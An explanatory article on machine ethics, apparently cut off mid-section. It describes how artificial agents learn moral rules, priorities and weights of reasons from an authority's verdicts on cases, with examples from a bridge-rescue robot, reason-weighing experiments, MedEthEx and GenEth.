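# Learning moral parameters from an authority's judgements on particular cases

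## What is learned, from whom, and why from cases

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and philosophy, try to build artificial agents that act in ethically acceptable ways. Programmers can give an agent moral guidance by writing rules, or by attaching numerical rewards to good outcomes and penalties to bad ones. Some researchers instead leave the moral part of the agent partly or wholly blank at the start. Somebody then judges what the agent should have done in particular situations, and the agent infers from those judgements the rules, rankings or numbers that will guide it in situations nobody has judged yet.

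### The bridge example

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small test world that makes the designs easy to compare. A robot has to carry a package from a northern shore to a southern one as fast as it can. A narrow bridge joins the shores, and everything else is water. People wander about and sometimes fall off the bridge by themselves. If the robot steps onto a bridge square where somebody is standing, it knocks that person into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the robot pulls them out. The robot can move one square in any of four directions, stand still, or pull someone out of a neighbouring water square.

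The two morally relevant facts here are whether someone is on the bridge and whether someone is drowning. They give four combinations, and three of them are easy. If neither is true, the robot should deliver its package. If someone is drowning and the bridge is clear, it should interrupt the delivery to help. If someone is on the bridge in its path and nobody is drowning, it should wait. In the fourth case, someone is drowning and another person is standing on the bridge between the robot and the drowning person. Going straight to the rescue could put a second person in the water, but if the robot waits, the first may drown.

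In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, which turns this world into working software, Dargasz (2025) notes that intuitions about the fourth case depend on how likely the collision is to push the person in, how much harm that would do, and whether a later rescue could still succeed. The worked examples that follow use Baum and colleagues' stipulation that the judge holds that the robot should go to the rescue, but they would work just as well with the opposite answer.

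### The learning loop

The loop starts with a *case*, which consists of one concrete situation, the actions open to the agent in it, and a chosen set of facts that describes it. On the bridge the description has two entries, so the hard case is described as "person on the bridge: yes; person drowning: yes". The agent acts or proposes an action. Then a *moral authority*, meaning the person, panel or system whose judgements the agent treats as correct, gives a *verdict* on which action the case required, permitted or forbade. When the agent has acted wrongly, the verdict can be a *correction*, which includes what the agent should have done and, in some designs, the reason. Before the next case, the agent responds by changing a *moral parameter*, meaning any adjustable part of the agent that affects its moral choices, such as a rule, a priority between rules or a number for how much something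 counts.

In Baum and colleagues' version, the authority is called the moral judge. It looks at the situation, the morally relevant facts and the action the robot took. If the action was acceptable, the judge gives no feedback. Otherwise it returns the obligation that the robot violated and the fact that grounded it, for instance "rescue, because a person is drowning". *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) keeps this form of feedback in a newer and more general design, where it comes from a "Moral Advisor". This advisor could be a user, an overseer, an expert committee, a set of norms that came out of a public process, or a mixture of these.

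The authority can also judge the cases in advance. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit fit the agent's parameters to a whole set of cases with known verdicts at once, so the agent never has to do anything wrong to learn.

The "because" in a correction gives a *normative reason*, a fact that counts for or against an action and that other such facts can outweigh. An outweighed reason still counts, so the person on the bridge is a reason against charging across even if the robot is right to charge. Jahn and colleagues expect reasons to stay fairly stable from one setting to another, since harm counts against an action in therapy much as it does in transport. This stability is part of why learning from cases might work, because a lesson from one case should carry over to others that share the same facts.

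The robot needs some things in place before it receives its first verdict. Dargasz's software gives it the two facts directly, through a function that reports whether anyone is on the bridge or drowning. The description has no entry for whether a person on the bridge is a strong swimmer, so no number of verdicts could teach the robot to take that into account. Baum and colleagues also assume that the robot already knows which next steps count as part of a rescue. They describe learning this as a challenge for later work, and Dargasz's robot learns it by practice.

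### Reinforcement learning in brief

The bridge robot acquires its practical skills through *reinforcement learning*, which works by trial and error. At each step the robot observes the state of the world, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. It aims to learn a *policy*, a way of choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Dargasz's simplest setup gives a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and 0 for everything else, with a suggested γ of about 0.99. A delivery on the eleventh step is then worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and one on the fifty-first only about 0.61, so the robot learns to hurry. Knocking people into the water doesn't change the reward, so the robot will also learn to walk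 straight through anyone on the bridge if that is the fastest way.

### The two rivals: moral rewards and hand-written rules

The obvious fix is to reward good conduct as well. Dargasz sketches a reward function that gives −1 when the robot pushes a person into the water and +1 when everyone in the water is out again. This gives sensible incentives in the three easy cases, but in the hard one the robot's choice depends on the sizes of the rewards. Suppose, in a constructed example, that the robot charges across, knocks the second person in, and needs ten steps to get both people out. Ignoring the delivery and counting from the collision, it scores −1 + 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.10. Waiting while the first person drowns scores 0, so the robot waits. If the reward for rescue is 2 instead of 1, charging scores about +0.81, so the robot charges. Whoever picks the numbers therefore decides the dilemma,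 quite possibly without noticing it.

It is also easy to write a reward function that doesn't quite match the judgement behind it. Dargasz intends the rescue reward in the software to be given when everyone in the water has been saved, but the printed formula only requires that someone was in the water a moment ago and nobody is now. Read literally, it would also give the reward after a drowning, because a person who drowns leaves the map. The program itself may handle this correctly.

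Baum and colleagues object more generally that moral rewards require someone to put the moral quality of actions into numbers, and that they leave the agent with no explicit justification for what it did beyond its estimate of the highest reward. Another worry is that the agent will act less morally in order to deliver faster. Dargasz describes a method that addresses this worry by computing how much weight the moral reward needs for the best policy overall to also be the morally best one. But the moral rewards the designer wrote down define "morally best", so the method doesn't help the designer choose between −1 and −2 for a push.

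Hand-written rules avoid the arithmetic. Baum and colleagues contrast their robot with the "normative supervisor" of Neufeld and colleagues, a filter that checks the available actions against a fixed set of norms and removes any impermissible actions. Anyone can read the rules, and the designer can state outright that rescue takes precedence over not pushing. But as Alcaraz and colleagues note, designers have to foresee all the ways in which context might matter.

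In the bridge example, a programmer could write down both rules and their ranking in a few minutes. Dargasz did nearly that, since the judges in the experiments are programs with hard-coded reasons and priorities. The robot therefore learns from cases what its teacher already has as explicit rules. Such experiments can show that rules can be learned from cases, but not that learning them this way was necessary. The argument for using cases has to come from larger domains. With twenty relevant facts instead of two, there are over a million combinations, and even if each fact gave rise to just one rule, the designer would have 190 pairs of rules to check for conflicts.

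Jahn and colleagues offer a more persuasive example, a hypothetical AI therapy assistant that starts with two hand-written rules: protect private data, and follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the assistant protects it and does nothing. Both rules are reasonable, but whoever wrote them hadn't anticipated this conversation. An overseer who sees the result can tell the assistant that it should have reported the danger, because the harm was foreseeable, and the assistant then acquires that duty. A designer can therefore combine rules and cases, writing the rules that seem clear and leaving the gaps to the authority.

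### What proponents hope to gain

The first attraction is that nobody has to write a complete rule book in advance. Proponents also like the form of the feedback. Telling someone what they did wrong and why "comes naturally to humans", according to Baum and colleagues, whereas few people outside a laboratory have practice in assigning a −1 or a +2. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Baum and colleagues left evaluation to future work, Dargasz's judges are programs, and Jahn and colleagues still list studies with human overseers among their plans. Human judges may also contradict themselves. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to avoid the problem at first by using an automated judge that gives only consistent feedback.

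The authority can also correct the agent after deployment. Dargasz values this partly because moral judgements change, and an agent with explicit moral parameters can change with them. In the design of Jahn and colleagues, people can revise the moral part without changing the part that pursues the task, so a robot that learns a new priority does not have to relearn how to deliver packages.

However, a correction usually comes after a mistake. By the time the authority tells the bridge robot that it should have gone to the rescue, the person may have drowned. This does no harm in a simulation, but a mistake by the therapy assistant could lead to a death. An agent that asks for approval before acting would need an authority who can answer in time. Correction after deployment is therefore most promising for frequent, mild errors and least promising for the rare, grave ones that people worry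 about most.

### One verdict, four kinds of parameter

Suppose the robot stood still in the hard case, and the authority tells it that it should have rescued the person in the water because they were drowning. How this changes the robot depends on its design and on what it already knew.

A correction may teach a robot a new rule or a priority between rules. If a robot in the style of Baum and colleagues had never treated drowning as a reason for anything, it gains the rule "if a person is drowning, rescue them". If it already had that rule and another against pushing people off the bridge, but no ranking between them, it will have picked one at random. The correction then gives rescue priority whenever the two conflict.

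In the approach of Alcaraz and colleagues, the verdict constrains a weight, a number for the strength of a reason. The drowning person counts in favour of the rescue with weight *d*, and the person on the bridge counts against it with weight *b*, so the rescue scores *d* − *b* and waiting scores 0. If the robot starts with *d* = 2 and *b* = 3 (invented figures), the rescue scores −1 and the robot treats it as forbidden. The verdict requires *d* to exceed *b* but does not determine by how much, so with *b* still at 3, *d* could be 3.1 or 5. Only further cases involving other reasons can narrow the range. Here too, the learning does not use the authority's "because". It uses only the right answers, since the designer has already specified which facts bear on which actions.

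The verdict can also change a probability. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman argue that an ethical agent must take other people's preferences into account while it is still learning what they are. A hypothetical bridge robot based on this idea might start by giving equal odds to two hypotheses, that the authority puts rescue first and that it puts not pushing first. If the robot assumes that a verdict reflects the authority's real view nine times out of ten, the correction raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 90%. A second matching verdict would raise it to almost 99%.

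The designs respond differently if the authority later gives the opposite verdict on an identical case. The ranking robot places each rule above the other, which is not a valid ranking. The weighing robot cannot find weights that satisfy both verdicts, so it has to get one of them wrong. The robot with probabilities goes back to 50%, which seems the most reasonable response, but it can do this only because someone told it in advance how often the authority errs.

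After the original correction, though, all four robots would go to the rescue if the same case came up again. The case description has no entry for numbers, so the robot with the ranking would still go if three people were on the bridge instead of one. Nobody has asked the authority whether it would want that. It is therefore unclear whether the agent learns what the authority means or just something that agrees with the verdicts so far. It is also unclear whether the method favours some moral views from the start. Dargasz argues that learning reasons from cases spares the designer from having to pick an ethical theory, but before the authority gave any verdict, somebody had already chosen which facts go into a case and whether the agent resolves conflicts with a ranking or a sum.

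## Learning how much each moral reason weighs

A robot that ranks its rules can record that rescuing a drowning person comes before not pushing someone off a bridge, but not by how much. Alcaraz and colleagues fit weights to judged cases, and these weights are meant to capture the size of the difference as well as the order. Their model builds on a common picture in moral philosophy, in which the reasons for an action go in one pan of a scale, the reasons against it go in the other, and the heavier pan determines whether the action is required or forbidden. Moral theories differ mainly over which facts go on the scale. A utilitarian would include only consequences, while the philosopher W. D. Ross, who believed in several independent duties, would add things like promises.

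### Reasons, and facts that change their weight

Each reason in the model speaks for or against one option. Its *default weight* is a number, zero or more, that measures how much it counts when no other fact affects it. Other facts matter only by changing a reason's weight. An *amplifier* makes a reason weigh more, an *attenuator* makes it weigh less, and an *undercutter* cancels it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives everyday examples. Someone's need for help gives a passer-by a stronger reason to help if nobody else is around, and a weaker one if the trouble is the person's own fault. A promise made under coercion may give no reason at all to keep it.

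Alcaraz and colleagues offer four formulas that turn the default weight *w* into a final weight *f*. The simplest is additive:

*f* = *u* × max(0, *w* + final weights of the amplifiers − final weights of the attenuators)

Here *u* is 0 if an undercutter with a positive weight applies, and 1 otherwise. The "max" stops a heavily attenuated reason from turning into a reason for the opposite. Modifiers can have modifiers too, so the calculation starts with the facts that nothing modifies and works towards the reasons. It always finishes, because the model allows only finitely many facts and no loops.

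An option's balance is the total final weight of the reasons for it minus the total final weight of the reasons against it. The options with the greatest balance are permissible. If there is only one, it is required, and the rest are forbidden. An option with more against it than for it can still be permissible if every alternative is worse.

Alcaraz and colleagues illustrate this with an example about a cake. A woman gives her adult child a piece of cake and makes them promise to eat it. The next day the two are on a video call, the cake is on the table, and a hungry niece is looking at it. The niece stole a toy from another child earlier but regrets it. The mother sees how hungry the niece is and cancels the promise. The only options are to eat the cake or give it to the niece.

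| Fact | Role | Default weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to eat the cake | for eating | 2 | 0 |
| Own pleasure | for eating | 2 | 2 |
| Niece is hungry | for giving | 3 | 3 |
| Niece's pleasure | for giving | 2 | 2 |
| Niece stole a toy | against giving | 3 | 1 |
| Niece regrets the theft | attenuates the theft | 2 | 2 |
| Mother cancels the promise | undercuts the promise | 3 | 3 |

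Eating scores 0 + 2 = 2 and giving scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so giving the cake away is required. Without the regret and the cancelled promise, eating would score 4 and giving 2, so eating it would be required instead. With just one of those two facts, the options tie and both are permissible. The cancelled promise has a weight of 3, but any positive weight would have the same effect.

The other three formulas multiply and divide. They also give the theft in the cake case a final weight of 1, but the four formulas can differ a lot in other cases. If a reason of weight 3 has amplifiers of weights 1 and 2, its final weight is 6 under the additive formula, 18 under the multiplicative one, and 12 under the two mixed ones. An attenuator can reduce a reason's weight to zero only under the additive formula.

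### Estimating the weights

The learning starts from an existing graph, which lists the facts that matter in a domain, the option each reason bears on, whether the reason counts for or against that option, and which facts modify which others. The graph lacks only the default weights. Alcaraz and colleagues offer no new method for obtaining it, but suggest that experts, such as professional ethicists, could describe it. The authority then judges which options were permissible in cases that contain some of the facts.

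Alcaraz and colleagues use a *genetic algorithm*, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, to find weights that fit. The program keeps ten candidate lists, each with one weight per fact. All the weights start at 2.5, the middle of the allowed range from 0 to 5. The program scores each list by the number of training cases in which the list reproduces exactly the permissible options. It keeps high-scoring lists and replaces 40% of the lists with offspring, made by cutting two parent lists in two and swapping the pieces. It also mutates lists by replacing one randomly chosen weight with a random number between 0 and 5. After 100 generations, it returns the best list it has found.

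The ten lists start out identical, so swapping pieces between them changes nothing at first, and all the early variety comes from mutation. The scoring is also crude, because a list that narrowly gets a case wrong scores no higher on that case than one that is far off. But the method needs very little information about the problem, and the random jumps help it move away from lists that no small change would improve.

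### Four experiments without a human judge

In the experiments, a program judged all the cases instead of a person. It generated a random graph with five options and weights between 0 and 5, drew 500 random parts of it as cases, and computed the correct verdicts with one of the four formulas. It then hid the weights, used 200 cases for training and kept 300 for validation. The "reasons" had no content beyond their position in the graph and their weight.

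In the first experiment, Alcaraz and colleagues varied the number of facts in the graph from 5 to 100, using the additive formula and averaging over 20 runs per size. Accuracy on the validation cases fell slowly, to roughly 90% with 50 facts, and was still well above 80% with 100. This is quite good, since 50 reasons without modifiers can combine into 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion, and the algorithm trained on 200. Running time grew roughly linearly with the number of facts.

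The second experiment tested whether the choice of formula matters. With 50 facts, each of the four formulas learned from verdicts it had generated itself and from verdicts generated by each of the others. All sixteen combinations scored between 90.3% and 95.7%. The multiplicative formula scored 92.1% on its own verdicts and between 93.3% and 95.7% on the others', which contradicts Alcaraz and colleagues' statement that every formula except the additive one did slightly worse on the others' verdicts than on its own. The additive formula had the lowest score, on its own verdicts. The hidden weights would have reproduced those verdicts perfectly, so the shortfall of nearly ten points must come from too few cases or too weak a search.

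In the third experiment, they corrupted the training data by giving each case a 10, 20, 30 or 40% chance of having its verdict replaced by a random set of options. They expected accuracy to collapse at the higher levels, but it hardly changed. In the fourth experiment, they skipped the learning, gave every fact a weight of 2.5, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The table compares the percentage of validation cases correct in these experiments with the percentage correct after learning from clean verdicts.

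| Formula | All weights 2.5 | Learned, clean verdicts | Learned, 40% chance of a random verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 62.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| Multiplicative | 69.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Mixed 1 | 72.6 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Mixed 2 | 72.5 | 94.6 | 94.2 |

### Why equal weights already do well

Guessing among five options would be right about a fifth of the time, so 62 to 73% is high for a method that has learned nothing. Equal weights do this well because the graph alone is enough to settle many cases. If one option has three reasons for it and none against, and another has one for and two against, the first wins unless the weights are very unequal. An undercutter removes a reason at any positive weight. Equal weights amount to counting the reasons that are left, which is often enough to find the right option.

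With equal weights, the bridge robot handles the three easy cases correctly but fails in the hard case, the one where it needed guidance. There, the reason for the rescue and the reason against it cancel out, so rescuing and waiting both score 0 and both come out as permissible. In a real domain, an authority would probably spend most of its time on such dilemmas, where equal weights should do worse than they did on random cases.

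Alcaraz and colleagues say that good weight estimates account for only around 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy, which is close to the gap between equal weights and a perfect score. Going by their tables, the weights the algorithm learned added 22 to 28 points. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the part of the model that a person would have to supply by hand.

### Random mistakes and biased ones

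The noise result makes sense because verdicts picked at random from the 31 non-empty sets of five options seldom agree with one another, so no list of weights can fit many of them. The correct verdicts are all consistent with the same hidden weights. With a 40% chance of corruption, about 120 of the 200 cases were still sound, and these were evidently enough. Tolerance for contradictory verdicts is an advantage over GenEth, an earlier system that derives principles from experts' verdicts but needs someone to remove the contradictions first.

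But human judges rarely make mistakes at random. A hospital panel might, for example, never give any weight to a patient's wish to go home. Its mistakes would all lean the same way, and the algorithm would reproduce them by pushing the weight of that wish towards zero. If the same panel also judged the validation cases, the algorithm would still look very accurate. Alcaraz and colleagues take the noise experiment to suggest that the algorithm is fit for real-world data, but the experiment can't show that. Their ethical statement does say that the framework is not yet ready for any real-world application.

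The synthetic data also favoured the method because the verdicts came from the same graph that the learner was given. Even when the learner used the wrong formula, the one that produced the verdicts was closely related. No experiment left a reason or modifier out of the learner's graph, but an expert describing a real domain could easily omit one.

### Different weights can fit the same verdicts

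A constructed example shows what the verdicts leave open. Reason A for a robot to attempt a rescue is that someone is drowning. Reason B against it is that there is a person on the bridge. Reason C, also against it, is that the robot is carrying medicine that a patient needs soon. The authority judges one case with A and B and another with A and C, and requires the rescue in both.

The weights 3, 2 and 2 for A, B and C fit these verdicts, and so do 5, 2 and 2. The two sets give different results when all three facts hold at once. Waiting scores 0. With the first set, the rescue scores 3 − (2 + 2) = −1, so the robot leaves the person in the water. With the second, it scores 5 − (2 + 2) = +1, so the robot attempts the rescue. The training verdicts don't distinguish between the two sets, so what the robot does depends on which one the search happens to find.

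A case that sets A against B and C together would settle the matter. If the authority requires the rescue, A must outweigh B and C combined, which rules out weights of 3, 2 and 2. If it forbids the rescue, 5, 2 and 2 is ruled out. If it permits both options, A must weigh exactly as much as B and C together, so this verdict narrows the weights more than either of the others. If the authority requires the rescue, A could still weigh 5 or 50, and the difference would matter in a case with a further reason against the rescue.

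Some of the freedom in the weights is harmless. Under the additive formula, doubling every weight changes no verdict, because only the ratios matter. The freedom is dangerous when different weights give different verdicts only on combinations of reasons that nobody has judged. Alcaraz and colleagues drew their training cases at random, which is a slow way to find such combinations. Since the algorithm holds ten lists of weights at a time, a natural extension would be to find a case on which the best lists disagree and ask the authority to judge it.

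Philosophers who try to work out the weights of reasons face the same difficulty. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, calls their method reverse engineering. We usually have clearer intuitions about whether an act is permissible than about how much each reason weighs, so we can work backwards from verdicts to weights, much as physicists infer what electrons are doing from what they can observe. Dalia Drai objects that somebody who can freely choose the default weights and the modifiers can fit any verdict. Tucker answers that the choices have to hold up across a wide range of cases, so a choice made only to fit one case will cause errors in others. A training set of 200 cases enforces this automatically, as long as the graph stays fixed.

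Tucker also warns that anyone who overlooks an amplifier can overestimate the default weight of a reason. A learning algorithm can make the same mistake. Suppose that in every training case where someone needed help, the robot was the only one who could give it, and the graph has no entry for that fact. The algorithm will then attribute the extra weight to the need itself, and the robot will abandon its medicine to help a swimmer even when the beach is full of lifeguards.

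### What weights can do that a ranking cannot

Weights allow several small reasons to outweigh a large one together. In a strict *priority order*, a ranking that determines which of two conflicting rules prevails, a reason at the top beats any number of reasons below it. Alcaraz and colleagues make this point about the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons, which uses such an ordering to compare reasons and so has no natural way to add them up.

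The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases that show the difference between ranking moral reasons and weighing them. Killing one innocent person to save two strangers is presumably wrong, but killing one to save a billion is presumably permissible. A ranking that puts the right to life above good consequences gets the second case wrong, and the reverse ranking gets the first wrong. Weights can get both right if the right to life counts for more than two saved lives and less than a billion. A designer could add a special rule for enormous numbers to the ranking, but would have to decide in advance where it starts.

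Weights can also imitate a ranking. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, each reason outweighs all those below it combined, so an agent that weighs reasons can learn a strict order if the verdicts require one. But the agent adds reasons up whether or not anyone has told it to. In the medicine example, the robot with weights of 3, 2 and 2 abandoned the drowning person because two lesser reasons together outweighed the rescue, although the authority had never said that they should. A robot that ranked A above both would have gone to the rescue, but the verdicts give no basis for either choice.

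### Do reasons really add up?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone rejects the idea that reasons always combine by addition. In the standard counterexample, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes heat more bearable. Suppose heat alone outweighs the pleasure of running, and so does rain alone, but the two together do not. Adding weights can't give the right answer in all three cases, because if heat and rain each weigh more than the pleasure, their sum must too.

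The usual reply is that addition applies only to fundamental reasons that don't overlap. Heat and rain matter because they make the run miserable, so the puzzle disappears if the agent weighs the misery itself. If the agent weighs both "it would cause pain" and "it would cause severe pain", it counts the same pain twice. Learning can partly correct for this. Severe pain always comes with pain, so the algorithm can treat the weight on "severe pain" as a supplement to the weight on "pain". It can't do this for heat and rain, because they do occur separately.

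Tucker discusses a harder case, in which the reasons are fundamental and don't overlap. Helping Bert alone has a weight of 10, and so does helping Ernie alone, but helping both has a weight of 18 because additional benefits count for a little less. Tucker proposes that each benefit attenuates the other, so that each weighs 9 when both are present, for a total of 18. The model of Alcaraz and colleagues can represent this, since one fact can be both a reason and an attenuator of another reason. Heat and rain can weaken each other in the same way.

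Keeling argues in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that the additive model has a more basic problem. Some acts are right only if two conditions both hold. For example, a shopper should buy a certain plant if and only if it needs little water and flowers in summer. Other acts are right if at least one condition holds, as when someone who still needs baked beans and a purple scarf should enter a shop that sells either. In Keeling's version of the model, a fact that would count for an act counts equally against it when absent. In both kinds of case, the sum must then be exactly zero when only one fact is present, or the model will give some wrong answers. A rule that breaks ties in favour of acting gets the shop right and the plant wrong, while the opposite rule gets the plant right and the shop wrong.

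This is a serious problem for the model Keeling describes, but a smaller one for Alcaraz and colleagues' model, in which absent facts have no weight and the alternatives have reasons of their own. If each good feature of the plant weighs 2 and its price weighs 3 against buying it, the shopper needs both features to have enough reason to buy it. If the price weighs only 1, either feature is enough. Keeling deliberately limits the argument to cases in which all such background reasons balance out, and rejects adding a fixed bias for or against the act as a repair. But a price isn't an arbitrary bias, and most practical choices involve something like it.

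So the weighing model can handle the standard counterexamples, provided someone has drawn the right graph. The algorithm adjusts the weights but never adds an arrow. If the designer forgets that rain makes heat more bearable, the agent will misjudge hot days, rainy days or days that are both, however many verdicts it receives.

### When the best option goes beyond duty

The rule that only the options with the greatest balance are permissible causes a separate problem. Suppose a bystander can save a child from a fire, but only by suffering severe burns. Many people would say that the rescue is admirable but that staying back is also permissible. With one weight per reason, both options can be permissible only if they tie exactly. A second child in the building would then break the tie and make the rescue a duty.

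In *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turn a later theory of Tucker's into a formal model that avoids this by giving each reason two weights. The *justifying* weight measures how well the reason makes an act permissible, and the *requiring* weight measures how well it makes the alternatives impermissible. An option is permissible if the justifying weight for it is at least as great as the requiring weight for each alternative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, while saving the child has 100 of each. Staying back is permissible because 500 exceeds 100, and saving the child is permissible because 100 exceeds 5. Staying back would still be permissible if there were two children and the requiring weight for saving them were 200.

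*From Metaethics to Machine Decisions* (Streit, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of Alcaraz's co-authors, uses a logic with a similar distinction to resolve paradoxes about acts beyond duty. An agent that learned both kinds of weight could represent more of what an authority thinks, but it would have to estimate twice as many numbers from the same verdicts.

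## Learning general principles and precedents

To predict what an agent will do in a new kind of case from its estimates of how much each reason weighs, a person has to add up the weights. Two other designs learn something closer to what a person might write down. One extracts a general principle from the authority's verdicts, and the other keeps the verdicts as precedents, which constrain later decisions roughly as earlier judgments constrain a court.

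### From scored duties to a principle

Ross's duties can conflict, and he left it to intuition to decide which one should prevail. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that people could then justify whatever they felt like doing by declaring the convenient duty the most important. They propose collecting cases on which ethicists agree and having a program look for the pattern in those judgements.

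For each case, an ethicist names the duties involved and scores the two available actions on each duty with a whole number from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction). The ethicist then says which action is right. For each duty, the program subtracts the wrong action's score from the right action's, and these differences make up a *positive case*. Swapping the two actions reverses every sign and gives a *negative case*, an example of a preference that the ethicist rejects.

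*Inductive logic programming* is a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In the Andersons' systems, it produces a principle made of clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference between two actions on each duty. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums of at least one clause. The program starts with minimums so low that every action counts as preferable to every other, then raises them until they exclude all the negative cases. If that also excludes a positive case, the program adds a new clause to cover it.

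In a constructed example, a care robot has two duties, preventing harm and respecting autonomy. When a patient refuses a medicine, the robot can either notify the doctor or leave the patient alone. An ethicist judges two cases.

| Refused medicine | Notify (harm, autonomy) | Leave alone (harm, autonomy) | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin tablet | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | Leave alone | −2, +2 |
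| Heart medicine | +2, −1 | −2, +1 | Notify | +4, −2 |

After the vitamin case, the program has to accept (−2, +2) and exclude its reverse, (+2, −2). Requiring an autonomy difference of at least −1 is enough, and with this principle the robot always leaves the patient alone. After the heart medicine case, the program also has to exclude (−4, +2), so it raises the minimum for harm in the existing clause to −3 and adds a clause that requires only a harm difference of at least +3. An action is now preferable if it is much better at preventing harm, or if it is not much worse at preventing harm and not clearly worse for autonomy.

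The robot can now handle cases that the ethicist never judged. If a patient refuses a tablet that makes no difference to their health, leaving them alone scores (0, +2) against notifying and meets the clause on autonomy, while notifying scores (0, −2) and meets neither clause. A refused antibiotic is a harder case. Suppose notifying the doctor scores +1 on harm and leaving the patient alone scores −2, with autonomy as before. Notifying is ahead by 3 on harm, so it is preferable by the new clause. But leaving the patient alone, at (−3, +2), just meets the minimums of the old one. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, which the Andersons' later system treats as a tie. The ethicist's verdicts covered harm differences of 2 and 4, but not 3.

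### Four verdicts and eighteen cases

The Andersons and Armen first used this method in MedEthEx, a program that advises on a single medical dilemma, in which a health professional has to decide whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The harm and the benefit at stake can each be absent, moderate or large, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. This gives 18 possible cases, and MedEthEx learned from four of them.

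| Refusal | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Medicine that would ease some symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, by a patient who denies having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, probably out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

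The program found four clauses. For this dilemma, they amount to the principle that one should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or forgo a large benefit. This principle also gives the answer that Anderson and colleagues consider correct in the other 14 cases.

The program learned a lot from four verdicts, but the cases were well chosen. The first three rows also fit a simpler principle, on which the professional tries again only if the decision is not fully autonomous and the patient is at risk of harm. An agent with that principle would not try again with the patient with the facial growth, who faces no harm but could gain a great deal. So the method needs an ethicist who knows which cases to show it. The correct answers came from the project's own ethicist and from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, so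 the result shows that the program learned its teachers' view efficiently, but not whether other people share that view.

The four verdicts also explain why the Andersons prefer clauses to weights. Suppose each duty has a positive weight, *h* for harm, *b* for benefit and *a* for autonomy, and the agent multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the results. It accepts the religious refusal only if 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*b*. It tries again with the cancer patient only if 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *a* must be smaller than *h* + *b*. But then 3*a* is smaller than 3*h* + 3*b*, and therefore smaller than 4*h* + 4*b*, so no positive weights fit both verdicts. The model of Alcaraz and colleagues could fit both with an amplifier that makes autonomy count for more when the patient's decision is fully autonomous, but only if someone had included that amplifier in the graph.

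### GenEth

MedEthEx was given its duties and scale in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a successor, *GenEth* ("general ethical dilemma analyzer"), that starts with neither. It adds duties and widens the scale as an ethicist enters cases. The Andersons used it to find principles in four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

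In the driving domain, the ethicist judged whether the car should take control from the driver in six cases. These involved five duties: avoiding collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. The ethicist judged that the car should take over if the driver keeps drifting out of the lane, greatly exceeds the speed limit for no good reason, or is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake. It should also take over if there is a bale of hay ahead and sudden braking would cause the vehicle behind to hit the car. It should not take over if the driver is changing lanes to avoid an object or speeding to get a passenger to hospital.

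GenEth found a principle with five clauses that fits all six verdicts. Three of the clauses each make an action preferable if it does better at one thing, regardless of anything else: staying in lane, avoiding collisions, or preventing harm to people. It is easy to construct a case where this goes wrong. Suppose the driver is about to hit a pedestrian, and the car can prevent this only by taking control and swerving out of the lane. Taking control is preferable because it prevents harm, but leaving the driver in control is also preferable because the car stays in its lane. The principle therefore treats hitting the pedestrian and leaving the lane as equally good.

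One more verdict would fix this error. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases do not cover all the ways the duties can interact, and their software identifies types of case that might refine the principle further. It also links every clause of the principle to the cases behind it, so a person who disagrees with the car's decision can find the verdict that led to it, which is much harder when 200 cases jointly determine a weight.

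To test the principles, the Andersons ran what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from the four domains and compared their answers with the system's. The ethicists' answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%, and on every question a majority of the ethicists chose the same answer as the system.

These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance. About 60% of the questions were cases on which GenEth had trained, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with GenEth every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Only about eleven questions were new to the system, and the published total combines them with the rest. The Andersons expect agreement to rise if the questions point more clearly to the ethical features involved. It probably would, but the new wording could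 hide gaps in the feature list, which are revealed when an ethicist disagrees because some other feature seems important.

### Why contradictions have to go first

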